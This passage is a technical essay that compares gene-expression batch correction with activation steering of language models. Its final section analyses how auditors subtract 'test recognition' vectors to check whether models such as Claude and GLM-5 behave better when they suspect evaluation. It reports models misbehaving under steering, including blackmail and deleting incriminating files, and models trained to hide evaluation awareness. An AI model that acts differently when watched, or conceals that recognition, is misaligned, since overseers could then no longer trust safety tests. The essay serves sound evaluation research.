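In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) independently tested the method on six traits in one model and on one of those traits in three others. In every case, it reduced how much of the trait the model learned. In their main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on malicious replies. The trained model scored 91.7 out of 100 for malice without an offset and 33.3 with one. Random vectors and sycophancy vectors of the same length gave almost no protection, so the direction of the offset matters.

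Grant and colleagues also measured which way each training step pushed the activations. Training pushed them towards malice without the offset, but slightly away from malice when the offset was applied. The one-number model predicts this reversal when the offset supplies more of the trait than the data contain. But preventing the reversal weakened the protection without eliminating it, so the reversal explains only part of the protection.

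The offset can also suppress harmless habits that the model should keep. When Grant and colleagues rewrote all the malicious replies in capital letters, the model wrote 99.4% in capitals after ordinary training, but only 50.8% after training with the offset. Stronger offsets blocked both the malice and the capitals almost completely. Adding instructions to be malicious to the training prompts gave similar protection against malice and reduced the capitals by a similar amount.

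Preventative steering resembles including batch as a term in the statistical model instead of correcting the data first, because the weights adapt while the offset is present. But the batch term is estimated from the data, whereas in preventative steering the operator computes the offset beforehand and fixes its size. Preventative steering is therefore more like a regression with one known term. In a linear regression, subtracting a known term before fitting gives the same result as including it in the model.

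Given that equivalence, the simple statistical argument cannot explain why adding the offset during training preserved so many more facts. A more likely reason is that the finished model runs without an offset that would disturb its later layers. Training could also adjust the weights to encode the facts without the trait.

The comparison with batch correction is also limited in explaining why the model did not fully learn to write in capitals. A linear model would have learned the capitals in full if the malice offset had no component for them, so either the offset overlapped with capitalisation or the two traits interacted during training. Every malicious reply was also in capitals, so the result resembles overcorrection in a confounded study, but the experiment does not show which explanation is right.

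The protection also varies with the trait and the model. Tang and colleagues tested sycophancy and hallucination in three models, adding the offset at a single layer. Without it, fine-tuning raised the traits to between 89% and 100%. With the largest coefficient they tried, the traits still ranged from 28% to 95%. Coherence did not fall, and MMLU varied by at most 2.1 percentage points as they changed the coefficient. Each result comes from a single training run, but together they are stronger evidence that the method preserves general abilities than that it prevents a trait. Chen and Arditi added offsets at every layer, which may be why their correction was more complete.

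## Why can results after a correction look more certain than they are?

Estimating the group and batch effects together avoids the loss of signal caused by zero-centring, but it can still lead to false confidence. Many analysts use the joint estimates only to subtract the batch effects, then compare the groups in the cleaned table as if there had never been any batches. This makes the margin of error too small.

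### An error that a whole batch shares

After the subtraction, a measurement in the additive model of Nygaard and colleagues is:

Y′ = overall level + group effect + (batch effect − estimated batch effect) + noise

The term in brackets is the error in the estimated offset. This error is the same for every sample in the batch, so averaging the samples doesn't reduce it as it does the noise, which differs from sample to sample.

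Suppose one batch contains 10 treated and 50 untreated samples, and a second contains 50 treated and 10 untreated. Measurements in the second batch are 3 too high, but the analyst estimates 3.4. Subtracting 3.4 leaves all its samples 0.4 too low, which lowers the treated average by 0.33 and the untreated average by 0.07. The treatment's apparent effect is therefore 0.27 too low. In a balanced design, both averages would have fallen by 0.2 and the difference between them would not have changed.

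So the correction replaces the original batch effect with a new one, which consists of the errors made in estimating it. Nygaard and colleagues point out that this is still an improvement if the original effect was larger than the errors, but can make the data worse if the original effect was small.

### The effective sample size

Only comparisons within a batch are free of batch effects, so they determine how precise the result can be. A batch with *a* treated samples and *b* untreated samples contributes *ab*/(*a* + *b*), the same weight used earlier for long and short replies. The effective sample size is the sum of these contributions. In the example, each of the two batches contributes (50 × 10)/(50 + 10) = 8.3, for a total of 16.7.

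The final analysis ignores the batches and compares all 60 samples in one group with all 60 in the other, which gives 3,600/120 = 30 instead of the 16.7 obtained when batches are taken into account. Standard errors are proportional to one over the square root of this number, so the reported ones are too small by a factor of √(30/16.7), or about 1.34. A test that should wrongly flag 5% of unaffected genes will flag about 14%, and one that should flag 0.1% will flag about 1.4%. The false positive rate rises proportionally more at strict thresholds, which geneticists need because they test thousands of genes at once.

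With ten times as many samples in the same proportions, the effective sample size would be 167 and the nominal size 300. The estimate would be more precise, but the reported standard error would still be too small by a factor of 1.34, because it would shrink at the same rate as the true one. For two batches of equal size, with a share p of samples treated in one and 1 − p in the other, the effective size is 4p(1 − p) times the nominal size. Zero-centring leaves the same fraction of the true difference.

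Nygaard and colleagues tested this by taking the worked example from the manual of sva, the software package that contains ComBat, and replacing the measurements with random numbers while keeping the same batches and groups. No gene could truly differ between the groups, yet the test statistics were too large. They then simulated 12, 120 and 1,200 samples, with the two groups split 1:5 in one batch and 5:1 in the other, and a batch effect on a tenth of the genes. There were too many small p-values at every sample size.

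### Two published data sets

In 2014 Towfic and colleagues compared Copaxone, a brand of the multiple sclerosis drug glatiramer acetate, with a generic version. They had 34 samples of cells treated with Copaxone and 11 treated with the generic. These were spread over 17 chips, along with 60 samples from other treatments, and several chips contained only one of the two drugs. When Nygaard and colleagues corrected the data with ComBat, preserving treatment differences, and then compared the drugs, 2,011 genes differed at a false discovery rate of 5%, a threshold meant to limit false positives to 5% of the list. When they used the uncorrected data and included the chip in the final model, 11 did.

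The reanalysis shows that most of the 2,011 genes appeared to differ between the drugs only when the analysis ignored the uncertainty in the correction. It does not show that the drugs have the same effect, since other statistical models have found differences in these data. The 2,011 genes are also not directly comparable with the published list, because the original team processed the data differently and counted two measurements of each sample as separate observations.

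The second data set comes from the paper that introduced ComBat, and compares control cells with cells in which researchers had inhibited the gene TAL1. The number of significant results fell from 1,003 to 377. The batches were only mildly unbalanced, with 6 treated and 2 control samples in one, 3 and 4 in another, and 9 and 6 in the third. The effective sample size is 6.8, compared with a nominal 7.2, so the imbalance alone makes standard errors only about 3% too small. Other steps in ComBat, such as rescaling the batches, probably account for much of the drop. Counts of significant genes can also change a lot when many genes are close to the threshold.

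### Remedies that keep the uncertainty

A balanced design is again the best remedy, because the offset errors then cancel when analysts compare the groups. *Propensity scores as a novel method to guide sample allocation* (Carry, Vigers and colleagues, 2023) extended this to several covariates at once. Its algorithm tries many ways of assigning samples to batches and picks the one that makes the batches most alike. In 1,000 simulations with 30 cases and 30 controls who differed in age and blood sugar, the largest error in any gene's case–control difference after ComBat averaged 0.32 with random assignment and 0.18 with the algorithm's assignment. Random assignment also sometimes gave standard errors below the true value, but only by about 2%.

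When the data already exist, an analyst can keep batch as a term in the final model. If the software doesn't allow this, the analyst can check whether the findings persist in a random subset of the data as large as the effective sample size.

*Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction on gene expression estimation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes another option, ComBat+Cor. The estimated shift depends on every sample in the batch, so subtracting it makes the corrected samples correlated. For a correction of averages, the analyst can compute these correlations from the design, meaning which samples belong to which batch and group. The analyst then passes them to generalised least squares, a form of regression that allows for correlated errors. The correlation matrix has no inverse, so the method first adds a little artificial noise to it.

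Li and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with the design of a real bladder cancer study. It had 57 samples in five batches, three of which contained only cancer samples or only controls. Of 20,000 simulated genes, 2,000 truly differed. The table shows the percentage of the other genes that each method wrongly flagged at a nominal 5%:

| Simulated batch effects | No correction | Batch in the final model | ComBat | ComBat+Cor |
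|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 0.4 |
| Small differences in average | 34.0 | 5.2 | 14.6 | 2.7 |
| Small differences in average and spread | 33.3 | 5.1 | 18.3 | 4.8 |
| Small differences in average, large in spread | 22.6 | 8.1 | 3.4 | 0.6 |

The effective sample size predicts the false positive rate in the second row well. The three one-sided batches add nothing to the effective sample size, so it is 6.3 instead of the nominal 11.9. This implies a false positive rate of about 16%.

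With small differences between batches in both average and spread, ComBat gave a list of 3,264 genes, of which 39% were false positives, though the target false discovery rate was 5%. ComBat+Cor gave 2,001 genes, of which 4% were false positives, and missed only 52 more true differences than ComBat did. On the glatiramer data, ComBat+Cor reduced the number of significant genes from 1,928 to zero.

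ComBat+Cor is less useful when the batches' spreads differ strongly. ComBat was already conservative on such data, and the extra adjustment reduced the share of true differences found from 98% to 94%. Li and colleagues recommend plain ComBat for these cases. When far too little artificial noise was added, ComBat+Cor found at most a third of the true differences in data whose batches had equal spreads.

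### What ComBat's shrinkage can and cannot do

Shrinkage is the pooling across genes that ComBat uses to steady its estimates. If γ̂ is the estimated shift for one gene and γ̄ is the average over all genes in the batch, the corrected estimate is:

γ* = w·γ̂ + (1 − w)·γ̄, where w = nτ²/(nτ² + σ²)

Here n is the number of samples in the batch, τ² is the variance of the true shifts across genes, and σ² is the variance of the noise. Suppose γ̂ is 3, γ̄ is 1, τ² is 1 and σ² is 5. With 5 samples, w is 0.5 and ComBat subtracts 2. With 50 samples, w is 0.91 and it subtracts 2.8, close to the original estimate of 3.

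Shrinkage reduces the offset errors, particularly in small batches, but every sample in a batch still shares the remaining error. It helps most when there is little to correct. If the true shifts are all zero, τ² is close to zero and ComBat subtracts almost nothing, which is why its false positive rate was only 5.6% in the first row of the table. When the shifts vary from gene to gene, w approaches 1 as batches grow, and the two-step error becomes nearly as large as it would be without shrinkage. The formula also uses the plain number of samples, so it overstates the precision of estimates from unbalanced designs.

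### Cross-validation can share the error

Testing on held-out data doesn't necessarily expose the problem. In *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates*, Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi (2014) randomly assigned real gene-expression samples to two groups, so that no gene truly distinguished them, and then added a batch effect. They trained classifiers to predict the group and estimated the error rate by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on most of the data and tests on the rest. They also tested the classifiers on separate data without the batch effect.

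On the separate data, the classifiers were wrong about half the time, as they should have been. Cross-validation gave a similar error rate when the groups were evenly spread over the batches, but it underestimated the error more as confounding increased. When each batch contained only one group, it estimated an error rate of zero.

Applying ComBat first, with group as a covariate, did not remove this bias when confounding was intermediate or strong. Soneson and colleagues suggest that ComBat retained the part of the batch effect that coincided with the groups. A more specific explanation is that they corrected the whole data set before splitting it, so the held-out samples had the same offset errors as the training samples. A classifier that learned those errors would also do well on the held-out samples.

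Under complete confounding, the bias reversed, and cross-validation made the classifiers look worse than guessing. ComBat could no longer use the group as a covariate, so it gave both groups the same average on every gene. If nine of a group's ten samples then average 0.1 above that common value, the tenth must lie 0.9 below it. A difference between the groups in the training samples therefore tends to be reversed in the held-out samples.

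When some genes truly differed and confounding was low, ComBat improved the classifiers and cross-validation was roughly accurate. Held-out data used for testing must not share the correction's errors.

### One steering vector and a thousand prompts

Steering has a similar shared error, although this parallel is an inference. An operator computes one offset from one contrast set and adds it to every test prompt. Any sampling error in the offset therefore affects all the results. If V is the variance in the average effect between offsets from different contrast sets, and S² is the variance between prompts, then testing N prompts gives:

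variance of the measured effect = V + S²/N

More prompts reduce only the second term. Suppose that effects vary between contrast sets with a standard deviation of 2 points, and between prompts with a standard deviation of 20:

| Test prompts | Standard error from prompts alone | Standard error including the offset |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

Steering differs from genomics here because the model runs with the flawed offset, so the test correctly measures the result. In genomics, an error in the offset creates an apparent difference that doesn't exist in the patients. An operator who will deploy that exact steering vector can therefore use the standard error from prompts alone. The larger standard error applies to broader claims, such as that difference-in-means steering increases warmth, or that one way of choosing examples is better than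 another.

Some work on language models already separates these sources of uncertainty. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) refits a vector of classifier weights on 200 resampled training sets to measure how much the weights vary, and separately resamples the test set with the classifier fixed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares separately trained models and includes the variation between training runs in its intervals, because resampling test questions can't measure that variation.

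*When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (2026), which studies differences between models' weights, resamples training runs first and then the prompts within each run. It notes that three runs are too few for a significant sign test, even if all three agree. If either direction is equally likely, the chance of full agreement by luck is 1 in 8 with three results and 1 in 32 with five contrast sets.

### How much offsets vary

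An operator can estimate the sampling error in an offset by splitting the contrast set in half at random, computing an offset from each half and taking the cosine similarity c between the two offsets. If their errors are independent and equally large, sampling error makes up about (1 − c)/(1 + c) of the squared length of the offset computed from the full set. That share is about 5% when c is 0.91 and 38% when c is 0.45.

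Those two values come from *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, which tested models that produce both text and images. Most offsets had split-half cosines of at least 0.91. The exceptions were image offsets for emotions and spatial relations in two models, which had cosines of 0.45 to 0.84. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* gives weaker evidence of stability because it drew its smaller sets from the same 500 pairs used for the reference offset. This overlap makes the offsets agree more than offsets from independent sets would.

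A stable direction matters only if its effect is also stable. *CircuitSteer* (2026) redrew the contrast examples for Gemma-2-2B and measured the stability of both the vectors and their effects. Its vectors are built from features found by a sparse autoencoder, so they are not plain differences in means. Their average cosine was 0.90 for toxicity and 0.97 for sycophancy. Toxicity fell by 0.175 (standard deviation 0.011) and sycophancy by 0.073 (standard deviation 0.003), but these standard deviations are very rough because they come from only two draws.

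Bodin and colleagues provide a better test for differences in means, using ten random contrast sets of 256 examples drawn from a pool. They scored how often the offset from each set could switch a model between refusing and answering. The scores ranged from 0.949 to 0.981 on one model and from 0.929 to 0.965 on another. These ranges suggest a standard deviation of about 0.01 between contrast sets. The reported standard errors for the offset from the whole pool were 0.008 and 0.011, but they cover only the choice of prompts. Including the variation between contrast sets would make these standard errors about one and a half times as large.

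The difference in scores between contrast sets is enough to affect a conclusion. Bodin and colleagues also built contrast sets from the examples that the first model had most likely seen in training, and report that the resulting offsets steered it better than offsets from random sets did. But the best of these offsets scored 0.979, which is within the range of the ten random sets. The scores are also close to the maximum of 1, which limits how much they can differ, so effects with more room to vary might differ more between contrast sets.

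### Errors that resampling misses

Random halves of a contrast set share its flaws, such as an imbalance in length, so the offsets computed from them can agree even when both are confounded. On the first model that Bodin and colleagues tested, scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 across data sets, so the source of the examples mattered far more than the random draw.

*Directional coherence and effect magnitude in single-cell CRISPR perturbation responses* (2026) makes the same distinction in genomics. It splits cells with the same genetic change into random halves and compares their average shifts, but treats agreement only as a check on sampling precision. A stricter test compares two different guides, the molecules that direct CRISPR to a gene, for the same gene. Across 104 genes, after accounting for effect size, how consistently cells shifted in one direction did not predict whether the two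 guides agreed (correlation 0.006). For steering, the equivalent of a second guide would be a contrast set that someone else wrote independently.

If examples come in clusters, which in text might be topics, templates or writers, an operator should resample whole clusters. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) did this in a speech model by computing each emotion's offset twice, from separate halves of ten speakers. The two offsets for anger had a cosine of 0.65, barely higher than the 0.60 between anger and surprise. For happiness, the figures were 0.60 and 0.59. Sadness was much more distinct from the other emotions. The size of this gap separated the emotions that steering could produce from those it could not. Using all ten speakers for every emotion had made the offsets look more alike, and about a third of that similarity came from the shared voices.

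### Choosing the layer and coefficient

Operators usually try many layers and coefficients and report the best result, which is another source of false confidence. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) uses 50 multiple-choice questions to choose a layer and another 50 to test it, sizes it describes as standard in earlier work. With 50 questions, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 7 percentage points. If 30 layers worked equally well and their errors were independent, the best would look about 14 points better than it was. The actual bias is smaller because all the layers are scored on the same questions, so their errors are partly correlated. Testing the chosen layer on separate questions removes the bias.

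*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) searches more widely. It tries every layer at two coefficients, then tests the nine layers around the best one at nine coefficients each. It chooses the layer and coefficient on a validation set. For their language comparison, Yang and colleagues instead chose each method's strength on the English test prompts, and they acknowledge that this may make the results somewhat optimistic.

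*Where Steering Signals Come From* shows that a finding can hold up under a stricter procedure. It compares offsets computed from the last token of the prompt with offsets averaged over the answer. For each of five random splits, it chose the layers and strength on one set of questions and measured success on a different set. The last-token offsets raised the success rate by 0.20 in Llama, 0.29 in Qwen and 0.28 in Gemma. The intervals for these increases allowed for variation between splits, target behaviours and questions, and all excluded zero.

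An operator who resamples the contrast set should choose the coefficient again for each new offset, using questions that are not in the final test. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that offsets from small contrast sets worked best at low coefficients, while offsets from larger sets kept improving at higher ones. Sampling error can explain this because it adds length to the offset. Suppose the true offset has length 3 and the error from a single pair typically has length 20. An offset from 10 pairs will then have a length of about 7, and one from 100 pairs about 3.6. The same coefficient therefore pushes activations almost twice as far with the smaller set, mostly in irrelevant directions.

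The operator can also repeat the whole search for the best layer and coefficient using the control described earlier, an offset from randomly split examples. Any effect this offset appears to have on the validation questions shows how much of the original result the search could have produced by chance.

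## What can a safety test on a steered model show?

Before releasing a language model, developers test whether it will do something harmful when it has the chance, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. A model that recognises that it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. Some auditors therefore subtract an offset for "this is a test" from the model's activations during the test and check whether it misbehaves more often.

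The result tells them about real use only if the offset changes the model's recognition of the test and nothing else that affects misbehaviour. In general, two things contribute to it:

rise in misbehaviour = (fall in recognition × effect of recognition) + other effects of the offset

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the scenarios it takes to be real and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of the scenarios as tests, auditors see it misbehave in 1% of them. An offset that cuts recognition to 30% raises the observed rate to 7%. If the offset also makes the model careless, adding another 4 percentage points, auditors see 11% and can't tell how much of the rise came from each cause.

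The offset is likely to have other effects too, because it may contain sampling error or nuisance features from the contrast set. Even a carefully made offset can have side effects.

### Anthropic's tests on Claude

The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's 2025 safety report on that model, describes a test of this kind on 100 invented scenarios. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test more than 80% of the time and misbehaved in none of the scenarios. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11%.

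Anthropic tried 14 vectors, subtracting one at a time at every token. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four were each the difference between the activations for two prompts. In one pair, the first prompt described the model as being tested in a simulated conversation, and the second described it as talking with a user.

All 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. With some of them, the model also misbehaved in up to 8–9% of the scenarios, though the rate for most vectors was either zero or between 1% and 5%. As a control, Anthropic steered with ten randomly chosen features, scaled to the same length as the other features. These reduced mentions of testing by less, and the model never misbehaved.

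The size of the disturbance alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the rise. The control is less convincing for the four prompt-pair vectors, because Anthropic scaled those separately. Anthropic also tuned the strengths by hand to make the effects as large as possible without garbling the text, which tends to exaggerate the largest effects.

The results also depended on the scenario. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the unsteered model always mentioned a test and never misbehaved, and steering led to misbehaviour in one or a few of them. In scenarios about financial crime, the unsteered model mentioned a test only 10% of the time and never misbehaved, and no vector led to misbehaviour. In longer simulated conversations, several vectors made the model's behaviour more concerning, and the strongest effects clearly exceeded those of random features. The model mostly went along with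 harmful instructions and did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

Anthropic considers whether its vectors might mix test recognition with ethics, but thinks this unlikely because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad conduct and the features don't appear to represent it. That argument is reasonable, but an offset contains every difference between the two activations, including ones that a reader of the prompts would not notice. In one steered response, the model deleted incriminating files without the reasoning that usually accompanies misbehaviour in unsteered responses. Anthropic suggests that steering may simply have degraded the model's reasoning, which would be one of the "other effects" in the formula.

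Anthropic also sampled ten responses from an earlier, unsteered version of the model to each of the 100 scenarios, and looked at the responses that did not mention a test. Four of the features predicted which of these responses were misaligned, but they explained little of the variation. This correlation can't be a side effect of steering, but it doesn't show that the features cause misalignment.

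### Later Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a revised procedure in which all four test-recognition vectors and the controls came from contrasting prompts. The controls used pairs of ordinary sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. Anthropic subtracted the vectors at every layer, at roughly the highest strength that did not produce strange text.

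Only the vector contrasting testing with conversation clearly increased misbehaviour in simulated conversations. The other test-recognition vectors and the controls had much smaller effects. In separate scenarios about blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero whichever vector Anthropic used.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a similar experiment on an early version of that model. The experiment used three vectors computed from automatically generated prompts that were matched except for the target concept. Subtracting any of the vectors moderately increased misbehaviour, but it stayed below the level of Claude Opus 4.6 without steering. One vector came from prompts about agents that behave differently when someone is watching. Those prompts describe conduct, so Anthropic's earlier argument, which relied on neutral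 wording, doesn't apply to this vector.

In both models, cooperation with users who wanted help with something harmful increased most. This is hard to interpret because a suspicious request is a sign of both a test and misuse. Anthropic acknowledges that wondering about a test may be part of how Opus 4.6 spots misuse, even in real use. If so, subtracting the vector makes the model more trusting than it would be with real users, and the steered test overstates the danger.

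### An unrelated vector with the same effect

Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute repeated the procedure on GLM-5, a model whose weights are public, using a scenario that gives the model an opportunity for blackmail. The details below come from Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated summary of the researchers' post, so they are less reliable than the system card results.

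One control vector came from two sentences, one about placing a book on the bottom shelf and the other about placing it on the top shelf. It reportedly changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector for test recognition did. The model usually resorted to blackmail when steered towards "bottom shelf", but when steered towards "top shelf" it did not, and it often said that it was in an evaluation.

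The effects were also irregular, and increasing the strength did not always push behaviour further in the same direction. The researchers still think Anthropic's experiments probably show a real effect of recognising tests, but they want more evidence before anyone relies on such results.

These findings don't contradict the much smaller effects of control vectors in Opus 4.6, since the models and most of the scenarios differ. They also don't contradict Ong and colleagues' finding that a random direction barely changed any of the behaviours they measured. Few of those behaviours involved a choice as finely balanced as whether to blackmail someone, and a random direction is a different kind of control from a vector built from the difference between two sentences.

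The book vector may have changed the model's blackmail behavior through a mechanism unrelated to test recognition, in which case a test-recognition vector could do the same. Or it may have changed test recognition, as the model's remarks about evaluations suggest. In that case, the result is consistent with test recognition determining whether the model blackmails, and the book vector was a bad control.

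### What makes a control fair?

Genomics has a similar problem with negative controls, which are genes that researchers already know do not respond to the treatment. In 2012 Gagnon-Bartsch and Speed proposed using them to estimate unwanted variation even when nobody has recorded its source. Any pattern that the control genes share across samples can't come from the treatment, so the analyst extracts these patterns and includes them as extra terms in the model for every other gene.

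Suppose one machine processed the treated samples and another processed the untreated ones. The control genes measure 3 higher in the treated samples, and a gene of interest measures 5 higher. If switching machines shifts all genes equally and the treatment doesn't affect the control genes, we can subtract 3 to correct for the machines, which leaves a treatment effect of 2. But if the treatment also raised the control genes by 1, the machines account for a difference of only 2, so the treatment's true effect is 3 and the correction has removed a third of it.

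A useful control gene must also respond to the unwanted variation. A gene that is inactive in the tissue reads close to zero on both machines, so it meets the first condition but can't be used to measure the difference between the machines.

A control vector needs to meet the same two conditions. It should leave test recognition alone, and it should disturb the model in other ways as much as the test-recognition vector does. The book vector may fail the first condition. *Finding features in transformers contrastive directions* suggests that random features may fail the second. It measured how pushing activations at an early layer along different directions changed them near the end of the network. Small pushes had little effect, but pushes along differences in means began to have a large effect at much smaller sizes than pushes along random directions or sparse autoencoder features.

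Vectors of equal length therefore don't necessarily disturb the model equally. The control vectors made from sentence pairs in Anthropic's later experiments are a better match for vectors from contrasting prompts, because both are made the same way. An auditor could also scale each control until it changes the later layers as much as the test-recognition vector does, and check that the control doesn't change how often the model recognises a test.

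One or two controls are not enough, because their effects can vary widely. If a test-recognition vector were no different from ten controls, it would still have the largest effect of the eleven 1 time in 11. Using nineteen controls would reduce that chance to 1 in 20. An auditor who tries many test-recognition vectors is also more likely to find one with a large effect by chance. Several of Anthropic's 14 vectors caused misbehaviour in Sonnet 4.5 while none of the ten controls did, and this is better evidence than the fact that one vector reached 8–9%.

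Prompts can serve as negative controls too, and they resemble control genes more closely than vectors do. If the model doesn't recognise a scenario as a test, steering has no test recognition to remove, so any rise in misbehaviour must come from its other effects. The auditor could measure this rise and subtract it from the rise in scenarios the model does recognise, assuming the other effects are the same in both. Unrecognised scenarios should be easy to find, since Anthropic detected signs of test recognition, spoken or unspoken, in only 7.6% of Mythos Preview's turns in simulated conversations.

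Control scenarios can mislead in the same way as control genes that respond to the treatment. If the model silently recognised some of the control scenarios as tests, part of the rise in misbehaviour there would be a real effect of recognition. Suppose misbehaviour rises by 6 points in the main scenarios and by 2 points in the controls, all because of recognition. Subtracting the control rise leaves 4 points, which understates the effect by a third. The model also needs some chance of misbehaving in the control scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 may have been so unlikely to misbehave in the financial crime scenarios that no offset of this strength would have made a difference, even though they looked like a suitable control because the model rarely mentioned tests there.

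### Models that behave differently in tests by design

Another way to check the method is to train a model to behave differently in tests, so that researchers know what steering ought to reveal. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, researchers trained a model in the harmless habit of adding type hints (optional labels in Python code) during evaluations but not in ordinary use. Steering made the model behave during evaluations as it did in ordinary use. The researchers had computed the steering vector before this training, so it could not contain the link the model later learned between evaluations and type hints.

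Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a § sign in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation. They first trained it on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models with this habit. Further training taught it not to mention evaluations or the sign in its reasoning. They then tried to change the model's recognition with a sentence in the system prompt or with a vector. The table shows the percentage of answers with the sign:

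| Type of prompt | No change | Told it is deployed | Told it is not in an evaluation | Steered towards deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 99.7 | 98.3 | 0.1 | 90.6 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 99.9 | 97.9 | 0.5 | 79.1 |
| Reasoning (BBH) | 63.2 | 61.0 | 0.9 | 37.9 |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Real users' conversations (WildChat) | 14.8 | 7.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

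Telling the model that it was not being evaluated almost eliminated the sign everywhere. Steering worked about as well on harmful requests, but the sign remained in nine out of ten answers to general knowledge questions. An auditor who saw only the general knowledge result might conclude that recognising tests hardly affects this model, even though its training made the sign depend on whether it recognises a test.

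The advantage of prompting depends on the wording. Telling the model that it was deployed worked less well than steering on every set of prompts, perhaps because, as Donnelly and colleagues point out, a deployed model can still be under evaluation. The test also favoured prompting, because the training documents state the rule and the best prompt says that the rule's condition doesn't hold. In a realistic safety test, a model might not believe such a statement, or might take it as a sign that it is being tested. However, a prompt doesn't push activations to values that no text would produce, as steering can.

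Donnelly and colleagues also tested whether vectors of this kind, including the one used for steering and one from Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.7, could predict which answers would contain the sign. The vectors' median scores were between 0.45 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The steering vector could therefore change the model's recognition of tests without reliably detecting it, so auditors need a separate way to check whether steering has worked.

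### Interpreting a rise, a fall or no change

If misbehaviour rises under steering, the model is at least capable of it in that scenario, whatever the cause. Attributing the rise to reduced test recognition takes more evidence. The rise should be larger than with fair controls and occur mostly in scenarios that the model had recognised as tests. Vectors that reduce recognition more should increase misbehaviour more. Anthropic found a noisy trend of this kind in Sonnet 4.5, with more concerning behaviour in settings where the model mentioned testing less. But mentioning a test may itself restrain the model, so the trend doesn't show that silent recognition has the same effect.

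Even when misbehaviour rises because the model recognises fewer scenarios as tests, the measured rate may not match the rate in real use. In the example at the start of this section, the steered model still recognised 30% of the scenarios, so the measured 7% was below the true rate of 10%. Auditors could try to extrapolate. Misbehaviour rose by 6 points as recognition fell by 60, so removing the remaining 30 points of recognition should add 3 and give the correct 10%. But if carelessness had added 4 points to the measured rate, the same calculation would give about 16%. The 8–9% for Sonnet 4.5 could likewise be too high or too low, and it applies only to scenarios designed to tempt the model.

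A fall in misbehaviour can also have several causes. Some models may behave worse in tests because they treat the tests as fiction. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that steering test recognition affects safety differently in different models, and Donnelly and colleagues note that even the direction of the effect varies. A steered model may also misbehave less because it is too confused to carry out a harmful plan. An auditor can check for this by giving the steered model harmless tasks of similar difficulty.

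A model's behaviour may also depend on what kind of grader it expects. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* uses a vector from 270 pairs of prompts that contrast an automated grader with a human one. Both prompts in a pair describe grading, so the vector is not meant to change whether the model expects a grader. Steering towards the automated grader still increased misbehaviour in scenarios about murder and corporate espionage, and slightly reduced it in one about blackmail. Results from this vector alone don't show whether the model was responding to the presence of a machine or the absence of a person. In follow-up comments on the post, researchers computed a separate direction for each grader. Steering towards the human one reduced misbehaviour, which suggests that expecting a human reader accounts for at least part of the effect.

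Finding no change is the weakest result, because it can mean that recognition doesn't matter, that steering failed to remove it, or that other effects cancelled a real rise. The sample may also be too small. If a model misbehaves in none of 100 independent scenarios, its true rate of misbehavior could still be as high as 3%.

In the blackmail scenario, steering nearly eliminated Opus 4.6's remarks about being in a test. Anthropic then used an activation oracle, a model trained to describe activations in words, and found that unspoken recognition of the test had fallen but was still fairly common. The lack of blackmail is therefore only limited evidence about how the model would act if it believed the scenario. The oracle is also an imperfect check. The best version that Donnelly and colleagues tried had a median score of only 0.63 on the model with the § sign.

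Auditors could steer more strongly until the model stops mentioning tests. If unspoken recognition of tests falls along with spoken recognition, finding no change in behavior would then be more convincing. But stronger steering also increases the other effects, and it may stop the remarks only by making the model less likely to explain itself, even though it still recognizes the test.

Steering may itself reveal the test to the model. Researchers have trained models to report when someone has added a vector to their activations. Ordinary users of a hosted model can't alter its activations, so a model that noticed the change would have a new reason to suspect a test, even though the offset had removed another. The models in that research were specially trained to do this, so their ability doesn't show that Claude or GLM-5 noticed the steering.

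If steering doesn't change a model's behaviour, a positive control would make that result more informative. In genomics, a positive control is a gene known to respond to the treatment, so an analysis that misses it is not sensitive enough. For steering, auditors could train a copy of the model to misbehave only when it doesn't recognise a test, then repeat the procedure on the copy at the same steering strength. If steering doesn't bring out the misbehaviour in the copy, the original result means little. If it does, the original result counts for more, although misbehaviour added by training may be easier to bring out than misbehaviour that developed on its own.
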